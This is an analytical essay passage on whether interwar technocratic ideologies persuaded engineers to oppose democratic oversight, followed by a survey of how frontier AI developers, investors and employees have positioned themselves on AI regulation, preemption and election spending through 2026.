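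Lippmann used a story of Darwin's to show how much such judgements depend on the interests of the person judging. Cats eat field mice, which rob the nests of the bumblebees that pollinate clover, so a village with more cats has better pasture. A farmer and a mouse would therefore disagree about the old ladies who keep the cats, because the cats improve the farmer's pasture by killing mice.

The legislature could give fuller instructions, such as to choose the cheapest plan that moves fewer than 500 people. That would favour the dams in the hills. But legislators might not think of protecting the salmon until an engineer proposed to block the river. The Spectator (1932) observed that to serve us, an expert must know what we want and whether we want it enough to give up other things. People often cannot say until they have seen the choices.

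It would therefore be better for engineers to draw up several plans and state who would lose under each, so that the legislature could hear from those people before choosing. Engineers should still have the last word on whether the rock will hold the dam, since the rock's strength does not depend on a vote.

The villagers might lose anyway, because 500,000 taxpayers can easily outvote 2,000 of them. Something like this happened in Tennessee. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams and sell power, with an engineer, Arthur Morgan, as its first chairman. Elected officials had real power over the agency. Roosevelt dismissed Morgan in March 1938 for refusing to substantiate charges against his fellow directors, and Congress investigated the agency that year. But its first big dam, Norris, had already displaced roughly 3,000 families. The agency paid landowners for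 their farms but generally gave tenants nothing. Tennessee also charged a poll tax, so many of the poorest families could not vote.

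## How far engineers were persuaded

It is hard to tell how far interwar technocratic ideologies turned engineers against democratic oversight, because the people who wrote manifestos left much more evidence about themselves than ordinary working engineers did. The case against giving engineers unchecked power would hold even if no engineer had ever wanted it.

An engineer who praised rule by experts in 1935 might have been persuaded by a writer such as Veblen. Or his motive might have been status, if he had wanted a better post all along and used the new doctrine as a respectable way to ask for one. Selection is a third possible explanation, since he might have had a platform only because the government had removed or passed over engineers who disagreed.

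### What each explanation predicts

If the ideology persuaded engineers, their opinions should have changed after they encountered it, and changed most among those who read or heard the most of it. Some should also have stuck with it even when that meant losing something, such as a job.

If concern about status led engineers to support technocracy, their complaints about rank and pay should predate the ideology. They should have adopted whichever doctrine promised them better posts and ignored the parts that did not help them. Engineers with the worst prospects should have been the most enthusiastic.

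If selection explains the change in engineers' views, individual engineers changed their minds very little while the profession as a whole changed a lot. For example, 20 out of 100 engineers might support the government. If the government then trains 400 more and admits mostly its own supporters, so that 300 of the new engineers support it, support rises from 20 to 64 per cent without anyone changing his mind.

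All three could have happened in the same country, or even to the same person.

### What American engineers said about Technocracy

The American Engineering Council, a federation of engineering societies, called Technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated", as Time's *Science* reported in January 1933. It accused the Technocrats of using questionable data and drawing unwarranted conclusions. Science News covered the rejection in *Organized Engineers Repudiate Technocracy* (1933).

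The council had grown out of a federation whose first president was Herbert Hoover. In 1921 a committee he had appointed published *Waste in Industry*, which blamed management for more than half of the waste it found and labour for less than a quarter. The council was therefore not simply defending business. Organised engineers had made part of Veblen's complaint themselves, though without concluding that anyone should remove the owners.

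But the council spoke for the leaders of the profession, and other engineers may have disagreed. In February 1933 the student magazine Ohio State Engineer asked the engineering dean and six professors at Ohio State University what they thought of Technocracy. None of the replies, published as *What They Say About Technocracy* (1933), endorsed Scott's programme. The dean wrote that engineers had no use for "exaggerations and extravagant claims". James Withrow, who headed chemical engineering, had heard Scott talk for about five minutes and thought every one of his chemical examples was probably wrong.

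Several of them nevertheless agreed with part of the idea. E. E. Dreese, who headed electrical engineering, thought it only reasonable to manage a technological economy by the science and technology that had created it. He said engineers did not find this "particularly new nor startling". C. A. Norman, a mechanical engineer, wrote that engineers could readily supply the comforts people wanted if simply told to go ahead, but that the economic system prevented them. Veblen had made much the same argument. J. C. Prior, a civil engineer, thought engineers should be able to improve the machinery of government, though probably not through Technocracy.

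Withrow also wanted more engineering thought in economics and social life. But he did not expect engineers to behave better than politicians once they had power, because "Greed will seize the reins" whatever the rulers are called.

Seven professors at one college cannot represent the profession, but their replies give little sign that Scott's movement persuaded them. Dreese said he was describing what engineers already believed, and he and Norman kept that belief while distancing themselves from Scott, who had made it famous. Such arguments were also decades older than Scott's movement, though some of the professors may have picked up the idea from Veblen and forgotten where they got it. Even so, none of the seven proposed abolishing elections, which goes much further than wanting engineering methods in government.

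### Who joined the Technocrats

Time also repeated a United Press claim that the Technocrats had secretly enlisted about 2,000 engineers, scientists and laboratory workers. If all of them had been engineers, they would have been less than 1 per cent of the roughly 226,000 engineers the 1930 census counted.

Even the movement's forerunner, the Technical Alliance, had few engineers. *History and Purpose of Technocracy* (Scott, 1965) lists the occupations of 15 members of the Alliance's organising committee. Four were engineers, counting Scott himself. The others included two physicians, an architect, a forester and an accountant.

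Later recruits were no more technical. Technocracy Inc. wanted the people who designed and ran the country's equipment, but Adair finds that they were not joining. By 1936 the organisation was telling members that they need not be experts, because their job when the price system collapsed would be to persuade the specialists to stay at their posts and to supply "pinch hitters for emergencies". A year later its Vancouver magazine published the claim that only about 3 per cent of North Americans had brains developed enough to become Technocrats. Members could therefore feel part of an elite without an engineering degree, which may have been a large part of the attraction.

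It is hard to say how many people accepted technocratic ideas. Technocracy Inc. kept its membership secret even from its members. Its Vancouver section reported a gain of 461 per cent in the year to August 1935, less a loss of 4 per cent, but gave no starting figure. Starting from 25 members, the minimum for a charter, would have given it about 139. The rival Continental Committee claimed 250,000 in May 1933, which Adair calls clearly inflated. American Heritage, relying on the historian William Akin, writes that many of Scott's colleagues seem to have agreed after the First World War that engineers should run the world, but it gives no count. It adds that their first attempt to organise fizzled out in the 1920s.

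The best evidence that Technocracy changed anyone's mind comes from Akron, Ohio, a rubber-making city where sit-down strikes had set workers against employers. In the autumn of 1938, as Jones describes in *Life, Liberty, and Property*, a graduate student interviewed 1,705 residents about the rights of large corporations. Answers were scored from 0 to 32, with high scores meaning support for corporate property. Adair reports that people just starting the Technocracy study course averaged 11.9, close to the random sample of the city, while those who had finished it averaged 2.9.

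A gap of nine points is large, especially since Jones found that the city's bitter labour conflict had had little effect on underlying attitudes. But the beginners and the finishers were different people, and the course took one evening a week for 15 to 20 weeks, so the gap could reflect who dropped out. If half of an entering class scored 20.9 and half scored 2.9, their average would be 11.9. If the first half then got annoyed and left, the finishers would average 2.9 even though the course had not changed their view of corporations. Jones would have had to interview the same people before and after the course to rule this out.

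Adair leans towards persuasion, arguing that attitudes scholars usually treat as reasons for joining a movement may instead result from belonging to it. If so, Technocracy could change minds quite effectively, but the Akron scores do not show how many of the people it persuaded were engineers.

### A revolt of the engineers

*The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), by the historian Edwin Layton, is the best-known account of what American engineers wanted. Layton described a profession divided between loyalty to employers and an ideal of professional independence. Reformers such as Morris Cooke and Frederick Newell, a former head of the federal irrigation service, tried to unite engineers and free their professional societies from business control, so that the profession could serve the public. Their effort had largely failed by the early 1920s. Layton called Scott's movement "a grotesque parody".

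On this account the ambitious phase came more than a decade before the Technocracy craze, so Technocracy cannot have caused it. Layton's reformers had their own ideology. They believed that engineers were logical and impartial, and therefore especially responsible for society. This ideology could have persuaded other engineers, but the evidence for that comes mostly from the reformers' speeches.

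Peter Meiksins made roughly this criticism in 1988, arguing that Layton had conflated a small elite that talked about public service with a much larger number of salaried engineers who wanted better pay and steadier work. The two groups cooperated for a few years and then stopped. The American Association of Engineers, which campaigned over salaries and helped members find jobs, had more than 20,000 members by about 1920, at least ten times the number of engineers and scientists that the Technocrats had supposedly enlisted in secret.

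If Meiksins is right, most of the rebel engineers wanted higher pay. Historians could miss this because, as Sinclair explains in *Local History and National Culture*, the literature on American engineers mostly covers the profession's central figures and the organisations they ran. Kline (2008) writes in *From Progressivism to Engineering Studies* that Layton's book is still prominent, although other scholars have revised and extended its account of how engineering became a profession.

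Layton criticised engineers of the 1920s for what Mannikkö, in *Brothers Professionally and Socially*, summarises as "sterile status seeking". Mannikkö finds their withdrawal from politics puzzling, because nineteenth-century engineering societies had lobbied openly for clean water, smoke control and municipal reform. Those engineers sought public influence by lobbying, which leaves decisions with elected officials. In the United States, engineers' wish for higher standing seldom became hostility to democratic oversight.

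### What joining the Nazi party shows

Herf found that before 1933 German engineers joined the Nazi party, which meant to abolish parliament, at about the same rate as other Germans. If a special ideology of technology had been driving them towards the party, their rate should have been higher. But nearly all engineers were men, as were more than nine in ten party members, so the fairest comparison is with other men of working age.

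Konrad Jarausch compared engineers with lawyers and secondary-school teachers in *The Unfree Professions* (1990). All three professions suffered from overcrowding and falling incomes under the Weimar Republic, and many of their members came to hope that an authoritarian government would restore their position. The similarity between engineers and lawyers is hard to explain by persuasion, because lawyers had no reason to read essays about technology and the German soul, and engineers had complained for decades that lawyers took the best posts. It suggests that both were responding to something they shared, such as the job market.

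Membership figures from after January 1933 are much weaker evidence of belief. The Nazi Party had about 850,000 members when Hitler took office and about 2.5 million by the time it suspended most admissions that May. Roughly two-thirds of its members had joined within those few months, just as a new law let the government dismiss Jews and political opponents from the civil service. An engineer at a state railway who joined that April may have believed in Nazism, wanted to keep his job, or both.

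The same problem affects comparisons between professions. According to the historian Michael Kater, about 45 per cent of German doctors eventually joined the party, a far higher share than in the general population. A profession could therefore be deeply involved without any theory of rule by engineers. The figure does not show how many doctors were convinced, since some joined to get posts left vacant by the dismissal of Jewish colleagues.

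Joining the Nazi Party early is better evidence that an engineer was persuaded. Between 1930 and 1932 the state of Prussia banned its officials from belonging to the party, so an engineer in its service who joined in 1931 was risking his career. Staying out does not show that an engineer objected, because he could design tanks for Hitler for ten years without joining.

After 1933, changes in who worked as engineers and who led them also explain much of the shift in the profession's expressed views. Nazis and their sympathisers now led the VDI, and the regime drove Jewish engineers out of the profession. The tone of the VDI's journal changed greatly between 1930 and 1938, but different people were deciding what to print, so the change does not by itself show that engineers had been persuaded.

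### Replacing engineers in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of selection. During the first five-year plan, about four new engineers graduated for every old specialist, the same ratio as in the invented example above. Vidumsky describes the profession changing from mainly liberal and Russian nationalist to mainly socialist and loyal to the party.

The surviving old specialists also conformed in public. But public conformity under terror is poor evidence of persuasion, because a frightened engineer would have said the same things at a meeting as a convinced one.

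Many of the new engineers were probably sincere. A miner's son who had become a plant director had good reason to think well of the system that promoted him. But the government had selected him for loyalty to the party, which was as hostile to independent engineers as it was to free elections. Soviet selection therefore explains why engineers stopped asking for autonomy, but it is not evidence that technocratic writers had persuaded them.

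### Whether engineers think differently

Perhaps interwar ideologies didn't need to change engineers' minds, because the profession attracts people who already like order and clear answers. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog have assembled the most evidence for this, including in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016).

In a list of 497 members of violent Islamist groups, mainly from Muslim countries, the university subject could be identified for 207. Of these, 93 had studied engineering, or about 45 per cent. The expected share, based on the number of engineering students in the countries concerned, was about 12 per cent.

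Gambetta and Hertog think engineers were over-represented among Islamist militants for two reasons. Many engineers in the Muslim world had expected good careers but graduated into stagnant economies. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs, they were not over-represented among the militants. Gambetta and Hertog also think engineering attracts more people who dislike ambiguity and prefer a firm social order, since engineers were over-represented even among militants in Western countries with better job prospects. Recruitment for bomb-making skills does not seem to explain the pattern, because violent left-wing groups needed bombs too, and Gambetta and Hertog found very few engineers in them, though they did find engineers on the extreme right.

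In a 1984 survey of American academics, about 58 per cent of the engineers called themselves conservative, compared with 51 per cent of economists, 34 per cent of scientists and 19 per cent of social scientists.

These figures come from much later, and militants are a tiny and unusual fraction of engineers. Even if engineers share a conservative cast of mind, it does not reliably lead to the same politics in different countries. A conservative American engineer in 1933 would probably have voted for Hoover and thought Scott a crank. In Russia, according to Vidumsky, most engineers before the five-year plan were liberals.

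Scholars also disagree about where the difference comes from. The gap should exist when students start university if people with certain attitudes choose engineering, but grow during the degree if the training produces it. Gambetta and Hertog favour self-selection. In a 2014 study, the sociologist Erin Cech found evidence for training. She followed more than 300 engineering students at four American colleges and saw their concern for public welfare decline during their degrees. Students of other subjects may also become less idealistic during college, so the decline alone does not prove that engineering caused it.

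The kind of work people did also seems to matter. *Tech workers as producers of technology in digital capitalism* (Gnisa, 2025) reviews a 1980s study of a British Aerospace plant in Bristol. Design engineers who worked in offices away from production tended to look down on manual skill and saw workers mainly as a source of disruption. Technicians who programmed the machine tools talked to the operators regularly and valued their knowledge because it improved the programs. The technicians' experience contradicted Taylor's belief that labourers' objections carried no information.

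In *Organizing Engineering Work*, Meiksins and Smith compared six countries and found that employers, the state, organised labour and the profession itself had shaped engineering differently in each. That variety makes it hard to explain the interwar years by a single engineering mentality.

### How strong the claim is in each country

The comparison over time is unusually clear in Japan, where engineers kept demanding higher office while their arguments for it changed from trade unionism to patriotism, as the status explanation predicts.

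In France, the most committed planners were engineers who had written the doctrine themselves. Some of them may well have persuaded one another at X-Crise, though not everyone there became a planner. In Italy, there is hardly any sign that Futurism reached engineers.

| Country | Evidence that ideology changed engineers' minds | Better-supported explanation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
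| United States | Weak; somewhat stronger for lay Technocrats | Older professional ambitions | Technocracy membership rolls, matched by name with the 1940 census |
| Italy | Very weak | Status, then selection | Engineers' journals; party files matched with the professional register |
| Soviet Union | Very weak | Selection | Personnel files and private letters from before 1928 |
| Germany | Weak overall; moderate for engineers who wrote in the journals | Status before 1933, selection added after | Party membership cards matched with VDI lists |
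| France | Moderate within a small circle | Status and opportunity at Vichy | X-Crise attendance, matched with careers after 1940 |
| Japan | Weak | Status | Kojin Club membership lists and magazines |

The German records are the most promising because most of the Nazi party's card index survived the war, and it lists members' occupations and the dates they joined. Matching a sample of the cards with VDI membership lists from 1930 would show whether engineers joined the party earlier than lawyers or teachers of the same age, and whether unemployed engineers joined sooner than those with jobs. For the United States, the University of Alberta holds a large collection of Technocracy material, and any membership rolls in it could show how many members were engineers.

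Historians still cannot use dates and occupations to distinguish a believer from a careerist who joined on the same day. They need letters or diaries in which the same person wrote about politics before and after encountering the ideology, preferably someone who stood to lose by agreeing with it. For the Soviet case, Vidumsky uses a partial substitute, the interviews that Harvard researchers held with refugees around 1950. Former Soviet engineers could speak more freely in these interviews than at home, but people who had fled the country were unlikely to have strongly supported it.

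## What AI developers and their investors say about regulation

Interwar engineers left few records of what they thought about democratic oversight. The positions on regulation of today's frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are easier to find. These companies write to governors, lobby Congress and sign or refuse codes of practice, and their founders and investors publish essays and fund political campaigns. But nearly all of this material comes from executives, lawyers and investors, so it is poor evidence of what the companies' engineers think.

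Executives and investors disagree widely about regulation. Some oppose most AI-specific rules. Others want one light national law that would preempt (override) state laws. Some support particular binding duties, such as publishing a safety plan. A few have called for giving someone the power to block or halt AI development, though not always for long.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued against restraining technology in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He claimed that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he concluded that only technology can sustain growth forever. He expected AI to cure diseases and prevent car crashes, and wrote that "any deceleration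 of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

He listed his enemies, which he said were bad ideas, not bad people. They included "existential risk", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle, which he blamed for holding back nuclear power. He also listed monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the officials meant to regulate them, as well as the credentialed expert, whom he called "unelected, and unaccountable".

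Andreessen objected to unaccountable power but relied mainly on markets to restrain it. A seller who disappoints customers has to improve or close. Market pressure works well enough when a chatbot gives bad recipes, but it does much less for people who are not customers. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients cannot punish the developer by cancelling a subscription.

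Andreessen's manifesto cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value, while everyone else gets the rest. Andreessen took this as proof that innovation is philanthropic. But the estimate is an average over many past inventions, so it cannot show that a particular AI model will do good. A company that receives so little of the benefit may also bear little of the harm, which is a common reason for regulating an industry.

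In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Andreessen did not discuss any AI law, and he called his outlook a material philosophy rather than a political one. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer seems right, since Andreessen names statism and bureaucracy as enemies, which is a position on what governments should do. The manifesto also borrows a sentence from Marinetti. Andreessen's firm still promotes it, and on 1 January 2026 reposted a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed it.

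### One national rulebook

Since 2024, Andreessen Horowitz has taken a narrower position than the manifesto implied, arguing that governments should punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate how models are developed. Someone who used a model to commit fraud would face ordinary fraud law, while the developer would have no special duty to test the model beforehand. Courts already know how to handle such cases, but they would usually act after the damage, which is a serious weakness if the damage is too large for anyone to repair or pay for.

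The firm also wants Congress to set national rules that override many state laws. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for preemption in March 2025. OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state rules in return for voluntarily sharing their models with the federal government.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, calling it too blunt, and suggested a national law requiring developers to disclose how they test for dangers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

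In December 2025, President Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws.

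A June 2026 draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered more in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

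Preemption can preserve democratic oversight if Congress replaces the state rules it removes, because voters elect Congress as well as state legislatures. The ban proposed in 2025 would have taken power from the states without giving any federal body new power over developers. The 2026 draft would at least have allowed auditors to examine developers.

### Which laws the companies accepted

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

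OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI wrote that the federal government should deal with such risks. Anthropic at first asked for changes, objecting to a proposed state agency and to penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of the changes, Amodei told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but he did not endorse the bill. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said that on balance California should probably pass the bill.

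Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and bars them from punishing employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar after the governor's amendments, but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed version and asked for a federal law as well. Google, Meta and xAI said much less about it publicly.

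The European Union's AI Act already applies to developers that sell in the EU. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the Act. Companies that refuse to sign the code must still comply with the Act.

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Preemption in 2025 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for changes; accepted it once signed | Asked for it | Signed |
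| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed | Opposed the ten-year ban; wanted a national disclosure law | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Mostly left comment to trade groups | Asked for it | Signed, with complaints |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step | Lobbied for the ten-year ban | Refused |
| xAI | Musk backed it | Little public comment | Little public comment | Signed only the safety chapter |

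OpenAI proposed changes to California's SB 53 that would have let a company comply by signing the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta said the EU code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. xAI objected to the code's copyright provisions. At the end of 2025, xAI also sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

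AI companies have been more willing to publish documents than to accept rules that could expose them to large lawsuits or delay a release. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 but accepted SB 53, which does not require outside audits. A company risks very little by praising a law that a governor has already signed, so Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 before it passed is better evidence of support than the statements that came afterwards.

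### Calls for the power to stop

Some AI executives have asked for far more control than either state imposed. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and for a government moratorium if the companies would not stop voluntarily. He announced xAI four months later. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and have the power to revoke those licences. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership.

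On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He argued that developers should pace improvements in their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", as quoted by Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. He also wanted independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that a slower pace was necessary.

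A public agreement to slow down gives nobody outside the companies the power to enforce it. Each company might sincerely want all of them to slow down but keep going because it expects to lose customers if it slows alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted a few days later that acting on the agreement would be harder. A regulator that could delay every company's models would solve this problem within one country, but bills to create one were still before Congress in December.

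The companies made a weaker promise at the White House on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Amodei, Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Each company would set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. According to the accord, it might later "make sense to codify these steps". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) interpreted the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

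Under the accord, an outside auditor would inspect each company, which is better than having no auditor. But the auditor's reports would go to the company's own directors, and the auditor could not block a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole enterprise. Amodei was more guarded and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

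### How good the arguments are

OpenAI relied heavily on competition with China in its March 2025 request for preemption, warning that a patchwork of state rules could slow American companies while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek caught up. Andreessen had earlier argued more broadly that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals.

The argument about China depends on how much delay a law causes. If an American developer is six months ahead, a safety review that delays a model by two weeks would leave it with most of its lead, while a two-year halt in America alone would leave it far behind. Publishing a safety plan should cause hardly any delay. China also has its own rules. Since 2023, many companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, though the rules are largely about political content. Worry about China can also be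 a reason for more government control. Anthropic, for example, has long supported strict limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies.

Developers and investors also say that officials know too little to write good rules. They can fairly cite Newsom's veto message on SB 1047. Legislators chose a model's cost and the amount of computing used to train it as measurable proxies for danger, and Newsom objected that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous.

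But officials know too little partly because developers have the information. A law that makes companies report accidents gives officials some of what they need to write better rules. Developers' knowledge is limited too. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that models were improving too quickly for researchers to continue safely. If he is right, leaving decisions to the people who understand the models best may still be unsafe.

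The complaint about conflicting state rules is strongest when it concerns the number of laws. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and a small company cannot easily track them all, though most do not pass and most have nothing to do with training frontier models. Laws can also differ without conflicting. A developer that reports an accident within 72 hours meets both New York's and California's deadlines. Laws conflict when obeying one means breaking another, which should be rare between these two states because their main laws on frontier models are similar.

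Andreessen's claim that delay leads to deaths could easily be true. Suppose an AI-designed drug would save 10,000 people a year. Delaying it by a month would lead to about 830 deaths. Suppose the delay also removes a 1 per cent chance of an accident. It would then prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if the accident would have killed more than about 83,000 people.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but counting only the 830 leaves out half of the calculation. And if slowing AI is a form of murder, then so is postponing a release because the company's own tests went badly, which most developers would not accept.

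Investors in start-ups also warn that regulation entrenches large firms. Complying with a rule may cost $2 million whatever the company's size, which is 10 per cent of revenue for a firm earning $20 million a year and 0.01 per cent for one earning $20 billion. The licences that Altman proposed in 2023 could have kept new competitors out altogether, and Anthropic might gain from rules that cost its rivals more.

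Legislators can deal with much of this by exempting small companies. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. But an exemption doesn't fully protect the many start-ups that build on models a larger company lets anyone download. If the larger company stopped releasing them for fear of lawsuits, the start-ups would suffer without having broken a rule. This was a reasonable objection to SB 1047, but it is much weaker against a law that mostly requires publication.

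### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 congressional elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

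The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. NOTUS reports that the network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the network's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who promote them.

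Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

All three Republicans that Leading the Future supported in the early March primaries won, with at least $500,000 behind each, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Two weeks later, AI and cryptocurrency groups lost many of the Illinois races they had spent money on, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026).

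The two networks fought directly over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Three other AI groups spent nearly $19 million in his favour, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Sledge counts only the two main networks and finds that they spent $21.3 million on this primary, about 42 per cent of their spending on all the primaries. Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation. A technology lobbyist told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure.

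The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated a few days before the vote that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the biggest exception, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports total AI spending of $79 million across 68 congressional seats. This agrees with *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which counts $250 million for AI and cryptocurrency together, about $170 million of it from cryptocurrency.

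In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. This suggests that party mattered more in those races than candidates' views on AI. Voters also seemed angrier about data centres than about rules for frontier models. On the same day, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

The money may have had an effect despite the lost races. White notes that cryptocurrency groups get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them, and election results will not show that a legislator dropped an AI bill to avoid a well-funded opponent. Still, some donors seem to have lost enthusiasm. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future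 a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction".

### Engineers who disagree with their employers

The donors are founders and investors, but some of the people who build the models have asked for tighter control than their employers wanted. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Newsom to approve SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta were lobbying against. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for protecting people who warn the public about risks. They argued that as long as government oversight remained weak, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

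Some employees have left the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit a few days before Amodei's essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

These protests show that some technical staff want outsiders to have more power over their employers, but not how many do. The companies employ many thousands of people, and those who sign letters probably feel more strongly than those who do not. Engineers who want stricter laws may also keep quiet to protect their jobs or valuable shares. Others sincerely oppose such laws. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued publicly against SB 1047 because he thought that regulating research would do great damage and that fears of catastrophe were far-fetched. An anonymous survey about particular laws, covering engineers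 at all five companies, would be much better evidence than the letters.

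## Whether the interwar comparison fits AI developers

Marc Andreessen took a sentence from Marinetti, and Elon Musk's grandfather was a Technocrat. Critics have drawn broad conclusions from these two facts. The historian Jill Lepore combines them into one story in *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk* (2025). In her account, Musk's outlook is Silicon Valley's dominant ideology and the endpoint of a struggle between autocracy and democracy that began more than a century ago.

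Comparisons between AI developers and interwar technocrats often merge three claims that need different evidence. To show descent, a critic needs evidence that AI developers got their ideas from the interwar movements. To show resemblance, a critic only needs evidence that developers argue the same way, even if they learned to do so elsewhere. To show shared consequences, a critic needs evidence that the public ends up with as little control as the interwar schemes allowed, regardless of what anyone believes. Evidence of descent therefore doesn't establish shared consequences, and a company could escape public control even if its founders had never heard of Howard Scott.

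### One word in thirty-four

In the English translation of *The Futurist Manifesto*, Marinetti wrote that "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown", to make them bow before man. In 2023, Andreessen copied that sentence and the two before it, about beauty and struggle, changing only one of the 34 words, "Poetry", to "Technology". He said he was paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place", and he included Marinetti in a list of "patron saints" at the end of his text.

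Andreessen therefore certainly borrowed from Marinetti, but only a little. He shares Marinetti's taste for aggression and contempt for caution, but not the politics that went with them. Marinetti glorified war, while Andreessen defends markets partly because they give people who would otherwise "raise armies" something peaceful to do. Nothing in Andreessen's manifesto resembles the Futurists' plan for a government of 20 elected technicians.

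Marinetti is also only one of 56 names on Andreessen's list, which includes neither Veblen nor Scott. The list does include Friedrich Hayek, an economist who opposed the interwar technocrats. Andreessen relies on him for his main argument against planning, which is that the useful information is scattered among the people closest to the buyer. In essays of the early 1940s, Hayek blamed the fashion for planning partly on engineers' habits of mind, which he traced to the École polytechnique, whose graduates had started X-Crise.

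### Musk's grandfather

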